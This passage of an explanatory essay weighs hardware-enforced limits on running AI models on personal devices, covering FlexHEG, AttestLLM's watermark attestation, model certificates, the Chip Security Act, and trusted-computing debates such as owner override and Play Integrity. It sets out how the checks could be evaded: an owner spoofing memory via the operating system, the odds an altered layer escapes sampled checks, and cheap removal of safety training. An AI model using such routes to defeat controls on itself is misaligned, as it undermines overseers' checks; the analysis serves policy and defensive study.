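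A check in the chip itself would be harder to remove. One commenter suggests this, citing Apple's chips, which block software that Apple hasn't signed. The post's author has built a proof of concept on AMD's server TEE, because CUDA's closed source code ruled out a version for NVIDIA's GPUs. The author thinks economics is a bigger problem than technology, since NVIDIA has little reason to limit which models its customers can run.

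### FlexHEG and Gomes's case for open release

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG), a 2025 proposal by Petrie and colleagues, would enforce rules below the level of the driver. As Gomes describes it, a tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which checks and can restrict how the chip is used. The processor could also confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model.

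The rules would be updatable, and the authority to change them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. The same hardware could therefore enforce the owner's policy or one imposed on the owner. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand even attacks by states, which is far more protection than current TEEs are meant to provide. They acknowledge that early versions may not be able to combine strong security with sophisticated rules.

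Gomes proposes that developers keep releasing open weights while chips record how people use the weights. He argues that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, users will turn to banned tools, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, which are harder for regulators to monitor. Many countries also have no data centres with suitable GPUs, so open weights may be their only practical way to run AI independently.

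There is evidence that people evade restrictions. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These figures don't show whether the restrictions reduced harm overall, because many other people may have complied.

Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

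1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation.
2. The most capable models run only in registered copies, so that nobody can secretly duplicate them.
3. Chips report their compliance at regular intervals, and lose some of their capability if they miss a report.

The first and third rules wouldn't make a laptop refuse any model. They also wouldn't cover the modification that matters most here, which is removing a model's safety training. Gomes cites a study in which researchers did this with ten examples and less than $0.20 of computation. He criticises the EU's AI Act because its thresholds exclude such small changes, but the threshold in his own first rule would exclude them too. The second rule is hard to reconcile with open release, since anyone who downloads the weights can run an unregistered copy on a chip that doesn't enforce the rule.

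### What carries over from data centres

Most proposals for governing AI through hardware concern data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys four mechanisms and recommends aiming them at the few companies that train the most capable models, rather than at start-ups or academics. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would affect few people outside those companies.

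| Mechanism | Use in a data centre | Use on a personal device |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Chips sign reports about the work they did | Could support a proven policy, such as the school's |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | Shows or limits how many chips work together | Almost none, because a laptop has at most one or two GPUs |
| Location verification | Detects chips smuggled to another country | Shows where a laptop is, but not what it runs |
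| Offline licensing | A chip stops after a set amount of work unless its owner renews the licence | Could switch off a GPU, but doesn't distinguish between models |

Offline licensing would be the easiest of these to use against a laptop's owner. The licence is a cryptographic key that the chip can check without an internet connection. An authority could refuse to renew the licence of someone it caught misusing AI, but until then her GPU would run any model she loaded. Like the other mechanisms, offline licensing would have to withstand physical attacks by the owner.

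FlexHEG would go mainly into new data-centre chips. A consumer version could use the same guarantee processor, but the tamper-proof enclosure would raise the price of every laptop, and the processor would need a way to recognise forbidden models.

### How AttestLLM checks a running model

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, designed a system specifically for phones and similar devices. It lets a device maker ensure that only its own language model runs on its hardware. The maker marks the model before selling the device, and a TEE looks for the marks while the model runs:

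1. The maker slightly changes the weights in each layer so that, for certain secret inputs, the layer's output contains a hidden string of bits. These strings average 20 bits per layer.
2. Each time the model has written 100 tokens, the TEE selects a few layers at random and copies them into protected memory.
3. The TEE runs the selected layers on the secret inputs and reads the hidden strings. If a single bit is wrong, it stops the model and resets the device.

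Between checks, a hypervisor watches the memory that holds the model and blocks the model if anything there changes.

Checking only a few layers saves time, but an altered layer may escape several checks. Suppose a model has *L* layers, someone has altered *t* of them, and the TEE checks *k* in each round. The chance that *r* rounds all miss the altered layers is

(C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*))^*r*,

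where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, of which AttestLLM checks four per round. With one altered layer, the fraction is 28/32, or 0.875.

| Altered layers | Chance of passing one round | Ten rounds | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 6.6% | About 1 in 800,000 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.4% | Practically zero |

Ten rounds cover 1,000 tokens, or about 800 words. A model with one altered layer would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of finishing an answer of that length, which may be all that someone wants from it. The maker could check more often or check more layers, but that would slow the model.

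The formula assumes that every altered layer fails its check, as all four did when the researchers fine-tuned four layers of Llama-3-8B. When they fine-tuned the whole model, every layer failed, so the first round would have caught it. But AttestLLM can't detect a jailbreak, because a cleverly worded prompt doesn't change the weights.

Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, running Android 13. These are averages over six models:

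| | 4-bit models | 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| Added time per token | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Added energy per token | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Added time with the whole model in a TEE | 472.8% | 626.3% |

The marks barely affected the models' accuracy. The large advantage over running everything in a TEE depends on a slow baseline, which moves the model piece by piece through a small protected memory. TZ-LLM, which lets the TEE use an accelerator, slowed reply generation by less than 5% on a similar class of device. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their marks with a stored hash for each layer, which would also detect changes.

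An owner who controls the operating system could get around AttestLLM, which was designed to guard against a reseller who replaces the maker's model before the customer gets the device. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy, and the hypervisor relies on it to identify the memory that holds the weights. The owner could make the operating system identify the approved model's memory while running a different model elsewhere. The maker could lock the operating system to prevent this, but the policy would then depend on that lock as much as on the watermarks.

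### Recognising a language model

A device can't refuse unapproved models unless it can tell when a program is running one. It could examine files, but an owner can rename a file of weights, or encrypt it and have her own program decrypt it in memory. She can also reorder the weights throughout the model, much as DistilLock does, so that the file has a different hash but the model gives the same answers.

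The device could instead examine the computation. Language models mostly multiply matrices, but so do physics simulations, photo editors and games that use neural networks to sharpen the picture. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that data centres could recognise the training of large models from the number of chips involved, a steady load near the maximum, and the pattern of communication between chips. These clues are of little use on a laptop, where a single chip processes short requests without communicating with others. Even in a data centre, an operator could disguise the work by adding irrelevant calculations or dividing it among several sites.

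In 2021 NVIDIA began selling consumer graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. NVIDIA soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one of the cards, and by May 2022 mining software could restore full speed. Ethereum mining was also easier to restrict than language models would be, because it used a single published algorithm with an unusual pattern of memory access.

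A device maker could avoid the recognition problem by blocking all unapproved software, as Apple does on iPhones. But Apple approves programs, and an approved program can load an unapproved model as data. Several apps in Apple's store already let people download and run open models. To block unapproved models, Apple would have to ban those apps or require them to check certificates. It would also have to restrict web browsers, since a web page can run a small model on the visitor's device.

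### Converted files and unfinished models

People who run models locally often change the files, and every quantized or converted copy has a new hash, so it would need its own certificate. Watermarks only partly survive conversion. When Zhang and colleagues marked a small Llama model before quantizing it and didn't mark it again, only 87.5% of its layers passed the check. AttestLLM solves this by adjusting the marks after quantization, but an ordinary user can't do that because the maker keeps the necessary data secret.

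Attested quantization, as in PAL\*M, could extend a model's certificate to a smaller copy, but few home computers have a trusted execution environment (TEE) large enough for the conversion.

The number of models is also a problem. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them variants of others. The forum post suggests requiring certificates only for dangerously capable models, such as those that reach ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. This would exempt most hobbyists, but the device would need a way to tell how capable an unlabelled model is. Otherwise, it must either block all uncertified models, so that weak ones need certificates too, or allow them all, including dangerous models whose owners have removed the label.

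Training is also a problem because the weights change at every step, so nobody can certify them in advance. A GPU that supports training has to run uncertified weights, and anyone with access to one could use it to run a forbidden model. Researchers would therefore need special machines or licences, and somebody would have to decide who gets them. A university could probably handle the paperwork, but a student or a two-person company might give up on fine-tuning.

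Nobody has settled who would issue the certificates. Browsers accept website certificates from many organisations, so a site rejected by one organisation can apply to another. If GPUs did the same, the least careful issuer would in effect set the safety standard for every GPU. A single issuer could be stricter, but it could also keep any model off people's computers. Gomes proposes regional bodies to verify compliance, and wants several parties to authorise any enforcement action, as with the controls on nuclear weapons.

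### Hardware already sold

A new requirement can't add a tamper-proof processor to a laptop someone already owns. Gomes accepts that old chips will remain uncontrolled for years, but argues that rules for new ones would still cover a growing share of computing power. He compares this to the phase-outs of leaded gasoline and ozone-damaging chemicals, which both allowed years of transition.

The comparison works fairly well for training the most capable models, which takes thousands of recent chips, but badly for someone who wants an open model to write ransomware, because one old graphics card may be enough. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3090, released in 2020, has 24 gigabytes of memory, more than twice what the weights of a 20-billion-parameter model take up at 4 bits per parameter.

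Old hardware also becomes more useful as models improve. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that drop, but smaller and more efficient models also let people do more with the machines they have. The people most determined to avoid the restrictions could keep an old graphics card or buy one second-hand, while a family replacing a broken laptop would have to accept the restrictions.

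### What US chip-security legislation covers

US lawmakers are close to requiring security mechanisms for AI chips, but their aim is to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require companies to show that advanced chips sold abroad haven't been diverted to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

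The bill allows inspections and sworn statements as well as technical checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the main technical method, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times its signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

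The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). NVIDIA didn't confirm this.

By November 2026, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text.

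The bill doesn't seem to cover consumer hardware. The clearest evidence is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June. It excludes ordinary main processors, all chips inside the United States, and products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. It doesn't direct the government to require an off-switch, or to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip. A family laptop would be exempt, and even the chips it covers could run any model.

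An earlier draft, filed with the House Rules Committee in July 2025, was less clear about consumer products. It defined the covered chips by their export-control category and allowed the government to narrow the list to data-centre products, but did not require it to. The draft might have covered the most powerful gaming cards, since exports of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090 to China have been controlled since 2023. Eastland reports that the final negotiations changed the Chip Security Act and two related bills only slightly, so the exemption for consumer products has probably survived.

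Foster wants to go further by introducing time-limited licences for high-end AI chips, which he proposed in a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Infobae reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence. Whether the bill would affect gaming cards depends on how it defines "advanced". Foster's plan would license the processor rather than the model, so an owner with a valid licence could still run a model without safeguards.

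## Who should set the policy on a personal device?

The debate over whether outsiders should be able to enforce rules on someone else's computer predates local AI. In the early 2000s, an alliance of Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD promoted "trusted computing", a plan to build remote attestation into ordinary PCs. Critics of the plan made most of the arguments that now apply to imposed AI policies, and later attempts to check browsers and phones tested some of their predictions.

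### The trusted-computing dispute

Schoen (2003) analysed the plan in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and described four features. Hardware would stop programs from accessing one another's memory. It would also protect keystrokes and the screen from spying software. Sealed storage would encrypt files so that only the program that saved them could open them, and only on the same machine. Remote attestation would prove to outsiders which software the machine was running.

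Schoen thought all four could improve security, but he objected to attestation in its planned form because it treated the owner as an attacker. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer. With attestation, the bank would know which browser they were using and could turn them away.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, explained in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) why companies might want this power. Economists had concluded that a software company is worth about the total cost of its customers switching to competitors, so a company in a mature market can grow by making switching harder. Anderson imagined a law firm that holds protected documents from a thousand clients and would need signed permission from each of them to change its word processor.

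In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, rejected the goal as well as the design. He called the plan "treacherous computing" because it would make computers obey media and software companies instead of their owners. He accepted that its supporters were often right about the benefits but thought these were minor compared with the loss of control.

Supporters replied that trusted computing is a tool like encryption, which can protect good and bad programs, and that owners could always turn it off. Anderson agreed, but warned that owners who did so might lose access to their files and bank accounts. He thought the consequences might be intolerable by 2008.

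That prediction was wrong about PCs. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman wrote that the TPM had failed as a way to enforce copying restrictions and that the existing chips weren't dangerous. He changed his mind in 2022. By then, newer TPMs supported attestation, and Google's checks were keeping some banking apps off phones with modified versions of Android.

### Owner override

Schoen's remedy was to keep attestation but let the owner falsify it. Under *owner override*, someone physically at the machine with the owner's credentials can make it attest to any software they choose, whatever is actually running. Viruses and remote attackers can't do this, so attestation still reveals their changes.

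| Who changed the software | Ordinary attestation | With owner override |
|---|---|---|
| A virus or an intruder | The evidence reveals the change | The evidence reveals the change |
| The son, without his mother's password | The evidence reveals the change | The evidence reveals the change |
| The mother | The evidence reveals the change | The evidence shows whatever she chooses |

With Override, the mother could defeat an imposed policy without attacking the hardware. She could create a pair of encryption keys herself and have the chip certify that they belong to a program the provider has approved. The provider's server would then send her the key to the weights, and she could run the model without its monitor.

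A proven policy would become weaker but still be useful. The school could no longer check whether the mother had switched off the homework filter, so it would have to trust her. It could still detect whether her son had switched it off without her knowledge, which is probably the more common problem.

Schoen also accepted that game companies would be unable to use attestation to stop cheating, and that researchers would be unable to rely on calculations done on strangers' computers. Employers would lose little, because a company that owns its laptops also holds the owner's credentials.

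Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* says the companies in the alliance resisted the idea. Current TEEs don't offer an override. A legal alternative would leave the evidence accurate but restrict how recipients may use it. Stanford CIS (2003) compared the two approaches without choosing between them. The legal approach's weakness is that a company can easily present an anticompetitive rule as a security measure.

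Owners can also benefit from the hardware without proving anything to outsiders. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) contrasts "lockdown", in which the machine starts only software that someone else has approved, with "certainty", in which the owner chooses whose signatures to trust and the machine shows her whether its software carries one. Certainty would suit an owner-set AI policy well, because the mother could learn that someone had replaced her guard model and could still replace it herself.

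### Web Environment Integrity

In May 2023, Google engineers proposed something close to Schoen's bank example. Wiser (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, announced work on Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would let a website request signed evidence about a visitor's browser and device. Google hoped sites could use it to detect fake engagement, automated advertising traffic and cheating in web games.

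EFF warned in *WEI?* that some sites would block everyone without an approved operating system and browser, and that new browsers would struggle to get approved. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, later described two losses of control. The attester would decide which devices and systems qualified, and each website would then decide which software to accept.

One suggested safeguard was a "holdback", in which browsers would decline a random share of requests for evidence, so that a site rejecting every visitor without it would lose legitimate visitors. But attackers could then pass as visitors whose browsers had declined. Owner override has the same problem, since a site's uncertainty about a device protects dishonest users as well as honest ones.

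Google dropped the proposal in November 2023. The Android Developers Blog (2023) announced a narrower experiment, which covers only web content embedded in Android apps.

### Play Integrity and alternative versions of Android

On phones, this kind of check is already common. An Android app can request a verdict on the device from Google's Play Integrity service, and the app's developer decides what to do with it. A device can receive the basic verdict even if its *bootloader*, the program that starts the operating system, is unlocked. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes two stricter verdicts. "Device integrity" requires a locked bootloader and a manufacturer's version of Android that Google has certified. "Strong integrity" also requires a security update from the past year. Google moved all apps to these rules in May 2025, according to Android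 Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*.

Google reports in Android Developers' *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to Play Integrity, because companies that adopt it probably take other precautions too.

GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, gets only the basic verdict because Google hasn't certified it. The project estimated in a social-media reply that about 10% of banking apps block it, and said that several banks, including Swissquote, had recently begun to allow it.

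Other banks are moving the opposite way. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), from the community site anoni.net, collects user reports that ASN's app began blocking payments on uncertified phones in mid-October 2026. The app still opens and shows the user's accounts, but payments often fail through Wero, a European system that is replacing the Dutch system iDEAL. The evidence is limited to these reports and the replies users posted, and some people could still pay.

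According to one of those replies, Wero's operator believes that Android's own hardware attestation can show where a key is stored but can't verify the app or the operating system. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* contradicts this. The signed certificate identifies both, so a bank could add GrapheneOS's published keys to its list of approved systems. GrapheneOS seems to be right, because it publishes working code for the check and Google's strong verdict depends on the same hardware attestation. Wero's operator may also want the extra fraud signals Google supplies, but that doesn't explain why it must reject a system whose identity it could check.

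A group of European companies, including the phone maker Volla, is developing UnifiedAttestation, an alternative to Google's Play Integrity in which members would certify one another's systems. It had no public timetable in 2026. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* quotes GrapheneOS's objection that phone makers would again be approving their own products. Galaxus' *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment* reports that GrapheneOS would prefer governments and banks to publish security standards that any project can meet, and to have small projects certified for free. Clubic's *Android : l'Europe s'attaque au système secret de Google qui contrôle vos applications* notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large platforms, doesn't directly target Play Integrity.

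Phone checks may also do part of what WEI would have done. GrapheneOS complains that Google's reCAPTCHA, which many websites use to keep out bots, sometimes makes visitors scan a code with an iPhone or a certified Android phone. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* notes that Google and Apple had not responded.

### The case for outside control

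An owner can have interests that others shouldn't have to accept. Anderson gives the example of a car's odometer, which the owner shouldn't be able to turn back before selling the car. With local AI, the most serious concern is harm to third parties, such as the classmate whom the son might harass. Sokhansanj cites a study of older local models in which more than half of the election disinformation they wrote was indistinguishable from human writing. He adds that direct evidence of misuse is limited because the misuse of local models is hard to trace.

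The best argument against restricting everyone's laptop is that the law can punish harassers directly, and that a determined criminal can find an unrestricted model anyway. This is persuasive for harassment, where a school or court can identify and stop the culprit, but punishment is a poor response to harm on the scale of an epidemic. Preventing such harm would justify heavy restrictions, but only if they stopped the few people capable of causing it, and a hardware lock is least reliable against those people.

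Outside control adds little for children whose parents already set the rules. Many parents never open the settings, which supporters of outside control can cite, but a protective default also covers those families and lets other parents change it. Mandatory systems can also have side effects for adults. The published plans for the EU's age-verification app listed Google's and Apple's device checks, and *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* urged the developers to abandon those checks.

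Employers have a stronger claim because they usually own the device and answer for what happens on it, but their employees still need some protection. Stallman imagines a manager who orders something risky in an email that later deletes itself, so the employee can't prove who made the decision. An AI monitor that controls its own logs could cause the same problem. Employers could reasonably set the rules on company laptops but let employees keep a record of decisions that affect them.

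In regulated professions, the client is the one who needs protection. A patient, for example, can't inspect her doctor's laptop, and a mistake there could expose her records. However, medical regulators already control the doctor's licence, and the clinic controls access to the records, so they can require safeguards for clinical work without controlling what the doctor runs at home.

### The case against it

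The simplest objection is that the mother paid for the laptop and should decide what it does. Ownership has limits, such as the rule against tampering with a car's odometer. But that rule restricts one narrow act, while a policy on a general-purpose model affects nearly everything the mother might write with it or ask it.

Outside control also threatens the user's privacy if it involves reporting. Sokhansanj points out that lawyers who use cloud models risk security breaches, and even the loss of legal privilege, because providers may log their prompts. A monitor that works offline and keeps no transcript would avoid most of this risk, so the privacy objection applies more to surveillance than to imposed rules in general.

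Censorship is harder to rule out. Anderson expected the first blacklists to cover pirated songs. He thought police would then obtain orders against images of child abuse, litigants would target allegedly libellous documents, and dictators would erase dissidents' work. He was partly right. In 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles in a dispute over rights, then apologised. But political writing hasn't been routinely deleted from personal computers in democracies.

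The update mechanism that delivers a ban on ransomware code can deliver a broader ban later, even if supporters of imposed rules are right that the first ban has nothing to do with politics. Sokhansanj notes that cloud providers' restrictions already block some legitimate uses in education and political organising. People can currently avoid those restrictions by running local models, but an imposed policy could remove that option. Publishing the rules and requiring legislation to change them would reduce the danger, at least in countries with independent courts.

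The critics' predictions about competition have held up well, as GrapheneOS's experience shows. Anderson also foresaw that anyone could modify open-source software, but the modified copy would lose the certificate that other systems require. A family that corrected an error in an open-source guard model would have the same problem. Open certification standards are the best response, provided that small projects can afford the tests.

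Restrictions can also prevent owners from studying and repairing what they own. European law lets companies reverse engineer products to build compatible ones, but Anderson observed that this gives them only "the right to try, not to succeed". Encryption can make the attempt hopeless. Restrictions on AI models would also hinder outside researchers who look for dangerous behaviour or test whether a monitor works. Providers could give approved researchers special access, but they would then be choosing who scrutinises them.

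### The law on removing controls

Anderson warned in 2003 that breaking trusted-computing hardware would be illegal in many countries. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and separately prohibits distributing tools for doing so.

An owner who removes the call to a content filter from open-source software and runs an open-weight model without it probably bypasses no such measure, though she may still breach the model's licence. Extracting encrypted weights from a TEE is much riskier legally, even on a laptop she owns. It is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, but a provider could strengthen its position by encrypting ordinary program code along with them. Anderson described console makers mixing copyright protection with compatibility controls in much the same way.

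The DMCA has exceptions for compatibility and security testing, among other things, and the Librarian of Congress grants further exemptions every three years. In 2024, the Librarian renewed permission to unlock smartphones to run other lawfully obtained software. The Librarian refused an exemption for researchers who test generative AI models for bias and similar problems, because their difficulties came mainly from online providers' own controls and not from the DMCA. The Librarian's exemptions cover bypassing a control but generally don't let others distribute the tools, so owners without technical skill may be unable to benefit from them.

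Courts have also limited the law. Anderson mentions an injunction against chips that let other companies' cartridges work in Lexmark printers. An appeals court overturned it in 2004. A lock that only keeps out competitors doesn't automatically qualify for protection. That reasoning might help an owner who removes an AI monitor without copying the weights, but courts don't seem to have tested it.

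### Attestation without identification

An owner may be willing to prove which policy her laptop runs but not want to identify the laptop. If its chip signs everything with the same key, the school, a bank and a shop can compare records and recognise it. The evidence can also reveal an unusual combination of software that could identify the laptop. Schoen (2003) warned in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* that attestation could disclose personal information even when owners opt in.

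*Direct anonymous attestation* hides the individual chip. Each chip has a secret number *f* and a credential for it from the manufacturer. When the chip signs evidence, it proves that it has a valid secret and credential without revealing either. It also sends

*N* = *ζ*^*f*,

calculated in a mathematical system where nobody can feasibly work backwards from *N* to *f*. If the chip picks a new random *ζ* each time, nobody can tell that two signatures came from the same laptop. If it derives *ζ* from the school's name, the school sees the same *N* every time and can recognise the laptop, but the bank sees a different number.

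This makes revocation harder. If a thief publishes *f*, every verifier can calculate *ζ*^*f* and reject matching signatures, but if the thief keeps *f* secret, verifiers don't know which signatures to reject. A school that notices misuse can block the *N* it sees, but it can't tell the bank which laptop to block. Some newer versions let a chip prove that it didn't produce a given suspicious signature, but signing then takes longer as the list of such signatures grows. Harder revocation is a serious drawback for an imposed policy, because the provider needs to know which device's key has leaked.

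Apple's Private Access Tokens instead give an Apple device a limited batch of single-use tokens, which websites accept without being able to link a user's visits. Mozilla notes that this privacy depends on the party that checks the device not colluding with the party that issues the tokens. Individual tokens are also difficult to revoke, so the issuer may have to revoke all of them or risk exposing their users.

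Mozilla proposes a different design, PACT, for websites that mainly want to limit bots. Any organisation with a hard-to-copy relationship to the user, such as a VPN company with paying subscribers, could vouch for her. A site that accepts this organisation gives her browser a credential with a hidden counter, and adjusts the counter according to her behaviour. The site revokes access by refusing to renew the credential. The design is still a sketch, and it couldn't prove that a homework filter ran. But with it, many services that only need to limit how often a user visits wouldn't have to ask what software she uses.

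### Arrangements between full control and none

Several arrangements protect other people to some extent and leave the owner in charge of the rest of her device.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Whom it protects best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-set policy with good defaults | The owner, starting from the supplier's settings | The owner, and others from careless use | Anyone who wants to cause harm can switch it off |
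| Policy administered by a parent or employer | The administrator | Children, or the company and its clients | Users can turn to another device, and the administrator may go too far |
| Proof required for one service | The service, for people who use it | The service and the people whose data it holds | If most services demand the same software, owners have little choice |
| Liability protection | Lawmakers, who list acceptable precautions | Clients and other possible victims | It has little effect on people who don't fear a lawsuit |

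Good defaults require the least effort of these options and should come first. They protect people who never change a setting, probably most people, and they avoid the disputes over attestation. Administered policies add protection where one person is already responsible for another's device.

A service can reasonably ask for proof when it has something specific to protect, such as a clinic's patient records. The clinic should ask only about the runtime that handles those records, accept any product that meets a published standard, and offer another way to do the work. ASN's reported check fails at least the second condition, because it excludes GrapheneOS for lacking Google's certificate without assessing its security. People are less free to refuse proof the more essential the service is, so banks and public agencies have a stronger duty to offer alternatives.

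Liability protection would reward precautions without requiring them. Sokhansanj proposes it in outline, and data-security laws offer a model. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence in some data-breach lawsuits if they followed a recognised security programme. A similar law could protect a clinic that kept a suitable monitor running and can produce its logs. Even with owner override, the logs would have some value as evidence, because a manager who falsified them would risk punishment for fraud.

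Such a law would hardly affect the family, since people seldom sue a household over what its AI assistant wrote. It could also end up imposing a policy on businesses. If the list of acceptable precautions named only one company's runtime, insurers might refuse to cover a clinic that used anything else.
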